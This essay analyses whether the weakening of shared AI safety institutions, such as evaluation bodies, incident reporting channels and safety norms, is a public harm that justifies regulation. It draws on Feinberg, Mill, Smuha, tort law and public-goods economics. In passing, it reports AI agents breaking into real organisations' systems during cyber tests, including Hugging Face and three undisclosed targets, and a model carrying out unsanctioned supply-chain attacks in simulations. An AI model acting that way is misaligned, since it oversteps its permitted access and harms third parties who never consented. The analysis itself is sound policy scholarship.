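# Whether the Weakening of Shared AI Safety Institutions Is a Public Harm That Warrants Regulation

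## The shared institutions and the question about them

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a handful of companies build them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as foundation models (models that learn from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The definition uses "could" because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in a new model, and its developer may not notice them. So someone has to test each new model and report any failures.

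Much of that work falls to shared safety institutions. A shared safety institution is a body, channel or rule of conduct for AI safety that several developers and the public rely on and no single developer owns. There are three kinds:

- An evaluation body is a government or independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or failures.
- An incident reporting channel is an arrangement by which developers or others report AI failures to a body that can learn from them or act.
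- A safety norm is a practice that developers expect of one another, whether or not anyone has written it down or made it binding.

Most of these institutions depend on voluntary cooperation, so a participant can usually leave or do less without breaking any law. A decision-maker has to judge whether this weakening harms the public and, if it does, whether the harm justifies regulation.

### The institutions at work

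The UK's AI Security Institute, a government evaluation body, depends on pre-release access, meaning the chance to test a model before the public can use it. It had that access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested the model before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. On September 28 the institute published a finding that Astra, in simulations, carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people install and trust. That finding is useful to a company deciding whether to let Astra work unsupervised on its systems, and to a rival developer whose own model may behave the same way.

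Incident reporting was tested most visibly in July 2026, when an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, described the intrusion and advised users to replace their access tokens. The company did not yet know whose model was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the intrusion came from its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. In a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, OpenAI said it was publishing early findings to help defenders and to help people gauge what models can now do.

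Anthropic, a rival, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which one of the company's Claude models had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The company halted its cyber evaluations on the day the review began and urged other laboratories to review their own evaluations. This is Anthropic's own account, but a company has little reason to invent break-ins by its own product.

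None of these disclosures needed a standing channel, since the companies posted them on their own websites. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the reporting threshold in the state's AI safety law. The July events are therefore better evidence of a channel's purpose than of one working. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sketches a fuller arrangement, in which developers would report both actual harm and near-misses to government, one another and independent experts. A near-miss is an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. The AI Incident Database, an early public collection with more than 2,000 reports when the paper was written, leaves out near-misses.

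The third kind of institution is a shared norm, and the clearest example is the expectation that each developer will publish a safety framework and keep to it. A safety framework is a policy stating which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Developers share the expectation, but each framework belongs to the company that wrote it, and OpenAI can rewrite its own, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra explains that the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. That ability met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful use.

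### Origins and legal footing

Most of these arrangements date from 2023 to 2025. In 2023 several leading developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations and let outsiders look for vulnerabilities. Some also promised the UK government early or priority access for safety research, as Kolt and colleagues record. That November the UK held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and set up its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute had begun testing models before deployment by February 5, 2024, according to its timeline.

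The United States also created an AI Safety Institute in 2023, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In 2024 NIST added a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations to advise on measurement, which grew from about 200 members to about 280, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports. Ten other countries have founded bodies like the British one, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

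In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, its primary role appeared to stay more or less the same. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Neither government gave its institute much legal authority. The British one cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The American one also works through voluntary agreements. It examines unreleased models from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the American centre in law, as Roll Call's *Federal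 AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

An executive order from President Biden required developers to give the federal government the results of red-team tests, which are deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The requirement was to apply at first to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to a class of biological models at a lower threshold. President Trump later repealed the order. California and the European Union, among other places, have some binding rules, but these do not replace the core institutions, which are voluntary.

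Critics of regulation can fairly argue that voluntary arrangements can start working sooner. The British institute was testing unreleased models about three months after its founding, and passing a statute would probably have taken longer.

### Who relies on them

Different people use the output of these institutions for different decisions.

| | Rival developers | Governments | Businesses and the public |
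|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation bodies | Which safeguards to strengthen before release | Which dangers to prepare for, and which rules to write | Whether to use a model, and within what limits |
| Incident reporting channels | Whether to search their own systems for the same failure | Whether to investigate, warn others or change a rule | Whether to replace credentials or tighten defences |
| Safety norms | How much caution to expect from competitors | Whether to leave a danger to the developers | How far to trust a developer's assurances |

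The evidence for this reliance is uneven. It is good for incident reports, because the July dates show one company's disclosure changing another company's conduct within days. For evaluation bodies, much of the evidence comes from the governments that run them. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* credits the institute with helping companies make deployment decisions, but the government has an interest in presenting its own institute as useful. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to write the US centre into law, told a hearing that the centre's evaluations help build a "regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that regulate particular sectors. A more modest kind of reliance, on shared software, is easier for outsiders to check. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect,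 the British institute's free testing software.

Inspect and published test results are close to what economists call public goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others and from which people cannot easily be excluded. But the institutions also provide things that are not public goods. The time an evaluator spends on one company's model is not available for the next. Kolt and colleagues would also let developers receive each other's reports only if they contribute information themselves, to prevent free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to provide it.

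An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The three organisations that Claude models broke into bore a cost of tests they had not agreed to and did not know about. Two of them also benefited from OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted the search that led to their being warned, and they paid OpenAI nothing for it.

### How an institution weakens

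Calling an institution weaker means comparing it with a baseline, an earlier or expected state, and the choice of baseline can determine whether it counts as weaker. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The interruption was a loss compared with the previous month, but even interrupted access was a gain compared with the autumn of 2023, before the institute existed. Sometimes there is no usable baseline. NIST never published records of its consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, as FedScoop observed, so an outsider could hardly show that the consortium does less than it once did.

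Weakening can happen in four ways, and they call for different evidence.

A participant may withdraw. According to ITPro, Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026 without first submitting it to the British institute, the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had given access to no organisation outside the US, so the company had not singled out his institute. Withdrawing breaks no rule when access is voluntary, and it is fairly easy to confirm once someone reports it.

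A participant may instead stay and break a commitment. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, and has not done so (reported in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Testing this allegation requires both the wording of the commitment and proof of what the company did.

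Corruption of the information is harder to detect. Hypothetically, a developer could give evaluators a safer version of a model than the one it sells or leave the worst details out of an incident report, and an official could edit a finding. People who rely on a false result won't take the care they could have taken if they had known that no test took place.

Finally, someone with authority may suppress the work. The US centre has stopped publishing its research, and officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. Some critics worry that someone could mute its findings in deference to the technology industry, or alter them, which would be corruption rather than suppression. Members of Congress have asked why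 publication stopped. Until someone answers, suppression is consistent with the facts but remains a suspicion.

Real cases can mix these. If Politico's report is right, the companies withheld their models from the British institute in September, but did so at a government's request.

### The order of the decision

A decision-maker can take the question in six steps. The case for regulation has to survive each of them.

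1. Has the institution really weakened? This takes a baseline and evidence that the institution does its work less well than before. The American renaming of 2025 would not count by itself, since the main tasks continued.

2. Is the weakening a public harm? A public harm is damage to an institution or condition that serves the public at large, as distinct from injury to identifiable persons. Hugging Face can list what the July break-in cost it. Nobody can list the people whom a cancelled test would have protected.

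3. How large is the loss? That depends on which decisions would have gone differently and on whether anyone else can do the work. OpenAI (2026) engaged two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, so a government institute is not always the only source of outside scrutiny.

4. Can developers repair the institution themselves? OpenAI disclosed the July incident although California did not consider it reportable, which counts in the developers' favour. Anderljung and colleagues call industry self-regulation an important first step but think it unlikely to provide enough protection. Their contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the doubt is not only an outsider's.

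5. Would the state do better? One reason to hesitate is regulatory capture, the steering of a regulator towards the interests of those it regulates. Another is that officials have interests of their own, as the reported White House request suggests. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour intervention, still warn that overregulation could stifle innovation. On the other side, some people expect that closer ties to the White House would bring the US centre more prominence and perhaps more money, as ABC News reports.

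6. By what means should the state act? It could fund an evaluation body, require reports, protect people who report candidly or penalise broken commitments. Developers do not all resist such measures: OpenAI has asked California to amend its AI safety law to "expand safeguards", as Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports. The remedy also has to fit the way in which the institution weakened. A law that makes developers hand over their models does nothing for an evaluation body whose own government keeps it from publishing.

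## When weakening an institution counts as a public harm

When the state regulates, it orders someone to do something and punishes refusal. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over a member against his will only to prevent harm to others, not for his own good or because others disapprove. Philosophers call this the harm principle. If the decline of a shared safety institution harms nobody, then on Mill's view the state may try to persuade developers to keep it going but may not force them.

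Showing that something is a harm makes coercion open to debate but does not settle whether it is justified. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* quotes a passage in which Mill gives society jurisdiction over conduct as soon as it damages other people's interests. Whether interference would promote the general welfare then "becomes open to discussion". Edwards explains in *Harm Principles* that there are several such principles, which give harm different roles. Mill made the prevention of harm a necessary condition of coercion. Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, thought it was always a good reason for coercion but not the only possible one. Harm is not enough by itself on either version, because a coercive rule must also be clear and public, respect basic rights and come from a legitimate authority.

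### Harm without a named victim

This section follows Feinberg's *Social Philosophy* (1973) in distinguishing private harm, which is injury to identifiable persons, from public harm, which is the impairment of institutional practices that are in the public interest. Tax evasion shows why he needed the second category. Nobody can identify the patient or pupil who went without because one person hid his income, but hospitals and schools depend on most people paying their taxes.

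The definition concerns practices, so it doesn't protect organisations themselves. If a government closes an evaluation body and another body takes over its tests with the same access and skill, the practice has survived. The practice must also be in the public interest, and somebody has to show that it is.

The idea is easy to overuse. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, a chapter of the same book, Feinberg discusses the British judge Patrick Devlin, who argued that the law may punish private immorality because a shared moral code holds a society together. Feinberg reads this as an application of the public harm principle. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart answered Devlin that a society may need some shared morality without needing the one it has now. By the same reasoning, the public may well need someone to test frontier AI models, but it does not follow that it needs any existing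 evaluation body in its current form.

Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, warns that people now make claims of harm in areas where the principle once barred regulation. If every unwelcome change to an institution counts as harm, the principle no longer limits regulation.

### Setbacks and wrongs

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg analyses harm as the invasion of an interest. A person has an interest in something when he has a stake in it, meaning he stands to gain or lose depending on its condition. Wanting something badly does not give him a stake in it. Most football fans, for example, have no stake in their team's victory unless they have bet on it. A person can also have a stake in something he does not want, such as his health. Feinberg calls health and sufficient money "welfare interests" because a person cannot do without them, whatever else he hopes to achieve.

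When an evaluation body declines, people have a stake in it if they depend on its findings, directly or indirectly. A hospital has a stake if it uses the findings to decide how closely staff must supervise an AI model. Its patients do too, even if they have never heard of the body, because that decision affects their care. Someone who only admires the body and is sorry to see it shrink has lost nothing in the relevant sense.

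In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg added that a setback counts as harm under the harm principle only if it also wrongs someone. A baker who loses customers to a better baker suffers a setback, but nobody has wronged him. An evaluation body that loses its best researcher to a company is in the same position. This requirement matters for voluntary institutions because their participants can often weaken them without appearing to wrong anyone.

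### Harm that many small acts add up to

Kernohan's *Rights against Polluters* sets out Feinberg's notion of accumulative harm, which many people cause together although no one person's action is sufficient to cause it. The example given is car exhaust, which can build up to an unhealthy level even though no single car emits enough to hurt anybody.

Safety norms can decay gradually. If one developer publishes a less detailed safety report than its last one, readers lose a little information. If every developer does the same for two or three years, outsiders can no longer compare the companies and developers no longer expect better of each other, even though nobody could identify a single report that ended the norm.

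Kernohan argues that appeals to rights are adequate for pollution from a single source but cannot justify protecting people from harms that are both public and accumulative. He concludes that regulation should aim to prevent harm to people's interests. This is hard to reconcile with Feinberg's requirement of a wrong, since it is difficult to say what wrong a single driver does by polluting. A legislature can create a wrong by limiting each driver's emissions, so that anyone who exceeds the limit breaks a duty. But that wrong exists only because of the regulation, so the regulation has to be justified by the damage to people's lungs. Similarly, the slow decay of a norm might justify a rule for the future, but it gives little ground for blaming any one developer for past conduct.

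The comparison with car exhaust fits evaluation bodies less well, because there are very many cars but only a handful of frontier developers. When one developer stops sharing its models, the evaluators can identify what they lost and when.

### Smuha's societal harm

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, gives the fullest account of this kind of harm for AI in *Beyond the individual* (2021). She starts from Feinberg's wrongful setback and distinguishes harms by whose interest suffers. In her example, a person of colour suffers individual harm when a biased facial recognition system discriminates against them. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to the members of a group, here the people of colour whom the system scans. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everyone holds, including people the system never scans. Here, that is the interest in living in a society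 that treats its citizens equally.

European law leaves much of the protection against AI to individuals who go to court. Smuha gives three reasons why this fails to protect the interests of society. People often do not know that a system has harmed them, which she calls the knowledge gap problem. The harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit (the threshold problem). And a person may consent to a practice because it benefits them, even though others bear the consequences (the egocentrism problem).

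All of these recur when a safety institution weakens. People are not told when a test that might have protected them does not take place, and each person's share of the loss is tiny. A business may be happy to buy an untested model because it is cheap, while the people whom a failure would hurt take no part in the sale.

Smuha writes about the damage that AI systems do to equality, democracy and the rule of law, not about the decline of evaluation bodies. Extending her category to that decline requires arguing that everyone shares an interest in someone finding out what a frontier model can do before people depend on it. That seems right for a model that could help an attacker disable a power grid, since people who never use AI would also lose their electricity. It is much less obvious for a model whose worst failure is a bad translation.

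Her remedies come from environmental law. Pollution in one city can hurt people in other countries and in later generations. The damage may appear years after the act, it often builds up from acts that are fairly harmless one at a time, and those who suffer it may be unable to prove their individual injury. European lawmakers therefore stopped relying only on victims who were willing to sue. Smuha proposes three mechanisms on this model:

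- Public oversight, in which authorities check that developers and users of AI meet set standards. Before a public administration adopted an AI system for its decisions, for example, it would have to assess the effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, publish the assessment and let interested people comment on it. Independent auditors could examine the system once it was in use.
- Public monitoring, in which an agency gathers and publishes independent information about AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency does for the environment.
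- Procedural rights for everyone: to obtain information that public authorities hold about their AI systems, to comment on public AI projects, and to challenge in court a decision that broke the rules, without proving any personal harm.

Evaluation bodies and incident reporting channels already do some of the monitoring, though they track dangerous abilities and failures rather than effects on democracy. This monitoring is the best reason to treat them as more than a convenience. If they stop working, the knowledge gap widens, and people cannot use the other remedies against dangers they do not know about.

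Smuha does not claim that environmental law is a perfect model, since damage to the rule of law is not visible and measurable the way an oil spill is. She proposes breaking an abstract interest into measurable parts, as published indexes of the rule of law do. The same approach would work for an evaluation body, since an outsider could count the models it tested before release, the days it had with each, and the findings it published.

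One can accept that weakening an institution is a public harm without supporting new legislation. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium, describes a similar gap in EU rules, which mainly address illegality or clear individual harm and miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI. The board recommends better enforcement of existing laws, with better access to data and closer supervision.

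### The objection that a volunteer may stop

A developer that lets a government institute examine its unreleased models does the institute a favour, and when it stops, the institute is back where it would have been without the favour. Someone who stops donating to a food bank does not thereby harm the people who eat there. Lichtenberg, in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"*, observes that nobody disputes the duty not to harm others, but philosophers disagree about whether there is a duty to aid and how far it extends. Treating withdrawal as harm seems to turn aid into a duty once somebody has given it.

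Legally enforcing every voluntary arrangement could also backfire. Edwards points out that when the law forbids one kind of conduct, some people also avoid related conduct for fear of prosecution. Similarly, a company that expects the state to enforce voluntary arrangements has a reason not to enter new ones.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on the baseline for measuring harm. An institute that has lost access is worse off than it was last year, but no worse off than if the developer had never taken part. The baseline could also be what the institute was owed. Tahzib quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*. Raz held that one can harm a person by denying him what is due to him and so leaving him worse off than he should be.

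If we compare an institution's condition with last year's, ending any voluntary help that it relied on would count as a harm. Comparing it with a world in which the developer never helped would excuse too much. By that standard, a lifeguard could leave his post and be excused because the beach once had no lifeguard. The remaining option is to compare what developers do with what they owe.

In *On Liberty*, Mill allows the state to compel certain acts for the benefit of others, such as giving evidence in court or bearing a fair share of the common defence. He also thought that people can harm others by inaction, although he wanted the state to be much more cautious about compelling anyone on that ground. Requiring a developer to give pre-release access to its model is rather like requiring a witness to testify, because nobody else can provide what is needed.

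A developer also differs from a donor to a food bank, because the donor did not cause the hunger. A chemical plant that keeps discharging waste water but stops letting outsiders sample it has done more than end a favour. This seems a good answer for a model with plausibly catastrophic abilities, but it changes the complaint. The threat to the public then comes from the release of a dangerous model that nobody outside the company has checked, and a legislature could regulate that release without any theory of harm to institutions.

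The objection has less force against some of the ways in which an institution can weaken than against others.

The objection is strongest when a developer withdraws openly and breaks no promise. The withdrawal is then a harm only if the developer owed the institution access, and the case for that duty must rest on the danger of the developer's product.

Breaking a commitment can harm the public because a promise changes what other people are entitled to expect. Suppose a government drops a testing bill because developers have promised to test. If the developers then break the promise, the public is worse off than if they had never made it, since it has neither the tests nor the law. A vague promise that nobody acted on gives much weaker grounds for complaint.

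When an evaluation body is corrupted, a hospital may read a falsified clean report and remove the doctor who checks a model's output. It would have kept the doctor if the model were untested, so its patients are worse off than if the evaluation body had never existed. This is a harm even by the baseline most favourable to the developer, and the deception is also plainly a wrong.

Someone who suppresses a finding is usually blocking help that other people want to give, rather than withdrawing their own. If evaluators are willing to publish a finding and developers are willing to let them, an official who prevents publication keeps it from people who want it.

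A government that silences its own institute is a harder case, because it pays for the work. In his reply to Devlin, Feinberg says people may change their institutions openly, by argument, example and legislation. He defines political subversion as the use of illegitimate means such as bribery, or the use of lawfully won power to extort and intimidate. Similarly, he says people may try to change moral beliefs by argument but not by force and fraud. A legislature that debates an institute's future and then closes it has acted legitimately, and voters can punish it for a mistake. If an official buries findings or threatens the staff, voters do not find out and so cannot respond. Some secrecy does serve the public. Evaluators who discover a working attack on a water system should not publish the instructions, and an official who stops them has done no harm.

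### The objection about counting twice

In an argument Edwards sketches, the state may coerce a person only if that person's breach of the law would give someone else a grievance, and a grievance requires conduct that harms or risks harming the person who holds it. Since an institution cannot suffer, damage to an evaluation body matters on this view because of the injuries that may follow. Adding the institutional damage to those injuries would count the same loss twice.

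This is correct as a point about arithmetic. Suppose a cancelled test would have cut the chance of a billion-dollar accident by one percentage point. Cancelling it adds $10 million to the public's expected losses. If the accident then happens, the total loss is $1 billion, not $1.01 billion. An estimate of the loss should therefore count either the expected injuries or the actual ones, but not both.

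A decision-maker has reasons not to wait for the injuries. Before an accident, the state of the institution is one of the few signs of risk that an outsider can see. After an accident, it may be impossible to prove that a particular test would have prevented it, so a rule that covered only the later injuries would often not apply in practice. The same difficulty arises in environmental law, and Smuha notes that its protections often aim to prevent damage rather than compensate for it.

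Some losses arise even without an accident. If businesses stop trusting published evaluations, they may pay for their own tests or refuse to use a model that is in fact safe. These losses should also be included in the total, but counted only once.

### The objection that a useless institution is no loss

Safety tests can miss the dangers they are meant to find, and incident reports can go unread. If an evaluation body has never changed a decision, its decline has not harmed the public. The public may even benefit, because an ineffective test can make people careless.

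Any test for public harm should account for this objection, because a practice that does no good is not in the public interest. Those who want intervention should have to show that the institution has been useful, not just active, for example that a developer fixed a flaw evaluators had found, or that one company acted on another's warning.

An institution may work badly because somebody has already weakened it. If evaluators need two months to examine a model and the developer gives them two days, the developer can't cite their thin report as proof that evaluation is worthless. A fair assessment would compare the institution's current work with what it did, or could reasonably have done, with proper access.

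The other limit concerns young institutions. An evaluation body may spend its first years hiring specialists and working out methods, and most of the benefit comes later. Closing it at that stage loses that later benefit, but expected benefits are easy to exaggerate, so a decision-maker can reasonably ask what specifically the body would have been able to test, and when.

### What courts already recognise

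Public nuisance, a long-established claim in American law, resembles Feinberg's public harm. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of judge-made law that many courts follow. Section 821B defines a public nuisance as an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. Traditional examples include blocking a highway and polluting a river. In deciding whether an interference is unreasonable, a court may consider whether the conduct significantly interferes with public health or safety, whether a statute or regulation forbids it, and whether it has a lasting effect that the actor knows or should know about.

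It would be hard to fit a weakened safety institution under this definition. According to the section's commentary, a public right is collective. The right not to be injured by negligence, for example, is an individual right even though everyone has it. A plaintiff would need to show that the public as a body has a right to have frontier models tested, and there is no settled authority for such a right. Private people can also normally recover damages for a public nuisance only if their injury differs in kind from everyone else's, so public officials would have to bring most cases.

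Courts also disagree about how far public nuisance law extends beyond roads and rivers. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered the drug company Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards repairing the damage of the opioid epidemic, finding that its marketing had created a public nuisance. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the judgment in November 2021, holding that the state's nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling lawful products. The court reasoned that such products rarely violate a public right, that a manufacturer generally has no control over them after selling them, and that liability could last forever. It described its earlier nuisance cases as dealing with discrete, local problems and left policy problems to the other branches of government. The ruling binds only Oklahoma's courts, and in 2022 a federal judge in San Francisco held the pharmacy chain Walgreens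 liable for a public nuisance over its part in the city's opioid epidemic.

A developer that only leaves a voluntary testing arrangement is harder to hold liable for a public harm than either company, because it has broken no duty. A government could more easily hold a developer liable for deceiving evaluators, but a fraud charge would probably work better.

When a safety institution weakens, the public mostly loses information, and federal courts have had to decide when missing information counts as an injury. A plaintiff in federal court must show an "injury in fact". Goldstein (2017), in *Standing, Legal Injury Without Harm, and the Public/Private Divide*, traces this requirement to the older rule that a private person seeking to enforce a public right had to prove special damages.

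In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to treat AIPAC, a lobbying organisation, as a political committee, which would have required it to disclose its donors and spending. The Supreme Court held that the voters had suffered an injury because they could not obtain information that, on their reading of the statute, AIPAC had to make public. The injury counted even though many other voters lacked the same information.

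*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) set narrower limits. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had marked the files of 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court allowed 1,853 of them to sue over the inaccuracy because TransUnion had sent their files to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the company had seen the false label. The plaintiffs also complained that TransUnion had sent them required information in the wrong format. The Court rejected this claim for everyone except Ramirez because the others had not shown that the format affected them. The Court distinguished *Akins* as a case about a law that entitles the whole public to certain information.

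Federal courts treat missing information as an injury to the public mainly when a statute entitles the public to it. A developer that shares its results voluntarily creates no such entitlement. If Congress required developers to publish evaluation results and a developer withheld them, a researcher or business that could say how it would have used them might have a claim like the voters' in *Akins*. Congress could not simply adopt Smuha's proposed right to sue without showing personal harm, because the injury requirement comes from the Constitution.

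The rules on standing determine who may sue in federal court, not what Congress may regulate or what an agency may enforce, and state courts have their own standing rules. The lack of a private claim today is therefore weak evidence that the public has suffered no harm.

### A test for public harm

Edwards reports that Feinberg began from a presumption in favour of liberty, which anyone who wants coercion must rebut. So those who say that weakening an institution is a public harm bear the burden of proof, and they should have to establish five things.

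1. **Use.** The institution did work that people outside the participating companies needed, and there is evidence that the work affected decisions. For a young institution, a specific and credible account of what it would soon have done may take the place of a record.

2. **Decline.** The institution does that work less well than a stated baseline. The person making the claim names the baseline and defends it.

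3. **No adequate substitute.** Nobody else does the same work with comparable access, skill and independence.

4. **Public loss.** The loss falls on the public at large, including people who do not use the product and did not agree to the risk. If it falls only on persons whom one can identify, ordinary private claims are the better response.

5. **A wrong.** Someone deceived the people who relied on the institution, broke a specific commitment on which others had acted, suppressed its work without a good public reason, or withheld something that he owed. A developer owes access only if its own model creates a serious danger that outsiders cannot assess without it.

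Suppose a developer secretly gives evaluators a safer model than the one it sells, and businesses rely on the result. This easily meets the test, provided no other evaluator has examined the real product. If the maker of a low-risk model withdraws openly, the case fails the last condition even if it meets all the others. The public has then suffered a loss, but not a harm in Feinberg's sense. A government may still replace what was lost, for instance by paying other evaluators. If it wants to compel developers to take part, it has to argue, as Kernohan does about pollution, from the interests at stake rather than from any wrong already done. It also has to show that the danger is grave enough to justify the duty.

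## Why developers underpay for shared safety and how to estimate the loss

Developers benefit from shared safety institutions, since an outside test or a rival's warning can save them from an expensive failure. But they may still pay less than the institutions are worth. Each developer may hope the others will pay, in which case an industry agreement could be enough to fix the problem. Or most of the benefit may go to people outside the industry, in which case developers could pay too little even if they cooperated perfectly.

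### Which parts are public goods

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others (rivalry) and whether anyone can keep people from using them (excludability). *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, applies this scheme to AI safety. An oil reserve is a private good, both rivalrous and excludable, while a stable climate is a public good, which is neither. A satellite network is a club good because its owner can shut people out, but one more user leaves no less for the rest. Ocean fish are a common good because any fleet can catch them and each catch leaves fewer.

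A shared safety institution usually provides several things, and they do not all fall under the same label.

| What the institution provides | Does one user leave less for others? | Can someone shut users out? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation body: published findings, free testing software | No | No | Public |
| Evaluation body: evaluators' time | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Incident reporting channel: public warnings | No | No | Public |
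| Incident reporting channel: reports that only contributors receive | No | Yes | Club |
| Safety norm: public trust in developers' assurances | Yes | No | Common |

Trust in AI developers is a shared resource, like a fishery. Every developer can use it to win customers and avoid legislation, but when one breaks its published safety framework, people may stop believing the others too.

How contributions combine also matters, and Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three patterns. Some goods need only one very good contribution. For example, one institute or one generous developer can write free testing software for everybody. Other goods, such as an incident database, depend on the sum of contributions. For a third group, the weakest participant sets the level. A norm of caution comes close to this if a single reckless release can do the damage, so one generous developer cannot maintain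 it alone.

The public-good label doesn't fully fit safety evaluation. Published findings are a public good, but evaluators can produce them only if the developer gives them access to the model. The developer can refuse, and a government can pressure it to refuse, as the White House reportedly did in September 2026. The public can go without findings because evaluators lack money or because they lack access, and a bigger budget solves only the first problem.

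Safety knowledge can also help people build more capable models, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Research into how a model works internally may make the model easier both to supervise and to improve. Blomquist and colleagues think that incident response protocols, documentation standards and shutdown mechanisms can be kept separate from capability work, but that much research on making models reliable cannot. Only some testing can be kept separate, because some evaluations require sophisticated AI reasoning. When a result is useful for both safety and capability, a developer has a commercial reason to keep it private and a government may have a security reason. Any estimate of the value of publishing should subtract the harm that publication might do.

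They also see a political risk in the label. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the danger may feel less pressure to deal with it.

### Five developers and one bill

Suppose five developers rely on the same evaluation body. A contribution to it costs 10 and yields total benefits of 40, so it is worth making, but whether anyone makes it depends on who receives the benefits.

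| | Each developer gains 3 | Each developer gains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the five together | 15 | 5 |
| Gain to everyone else | 25 | 35 |
| If one developer pays the whole 10 | It loses 7 | It loses 9 |
| If all five pay 2 each | Each ends up 1 ahead | Each ends up 1 behind |

When each developer gains 3, none will pay the full cost alone, but all five would be better off splitting it. The obstacle is free-riding, since a developer that stays out while the others pay saves 2 and still gains 3. The other four would still benefit from paying 2.50 each. If a second developer leaves, the last three would have to pay 3.33 each for a gain of 3, and the arrangement collapses. An industry body can solve this problem if it can make its members pay their share. It could, for instance, withhold something developers need, such as incident reports, from those that don't pay.

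When each developer gains 1, an industry body cannot help, because its members would together pay 10 to gain 5. This is an externality rather than free-riding, because a further 35 in benefits would go to everyone else. The money or the compulsion therefore has to come from outside the industry. The state is the obvious source, though large customers or insurers might pay for tests that protect them.

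In this example, an industry body can work if each developer gains more than 2. If any single developer gained more than 10, it would pay the full cost itself. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to states, but it could also apply to a dominant developer whose business would suffer most from a public loss of confidence.

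An industry body that funds some testing has shown that it can overcome free-riding, but it may still fund too little. Suppose a second contribution also costs 10 but yields only 20, of which each of the five developers gets 1.5. Together they would gain 7.5, less than the cost, so they would decline to pay, although society as a whole would come out 10 ahead.

Competition can increase what a developer loses by contributing. If contributing delays its release and sales worth 6 go to its rivals, a developer that contributes alone loses 13 instead of 7. But the rivals gain those sales, so the five developers together still get 15 for a contribution of 10, and an obligation on all of them would remove the fear of falling behind. If the sales went to a foreign developer outside the agreement, the industry would lose the 6 as well, bringing its total cost to 16, more than the 15 it gains. A developer's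 complaint that safety work costs it business therefore supports an industry agreement if the business goes to other members, but weakens the case for one if it goes to outsiders.

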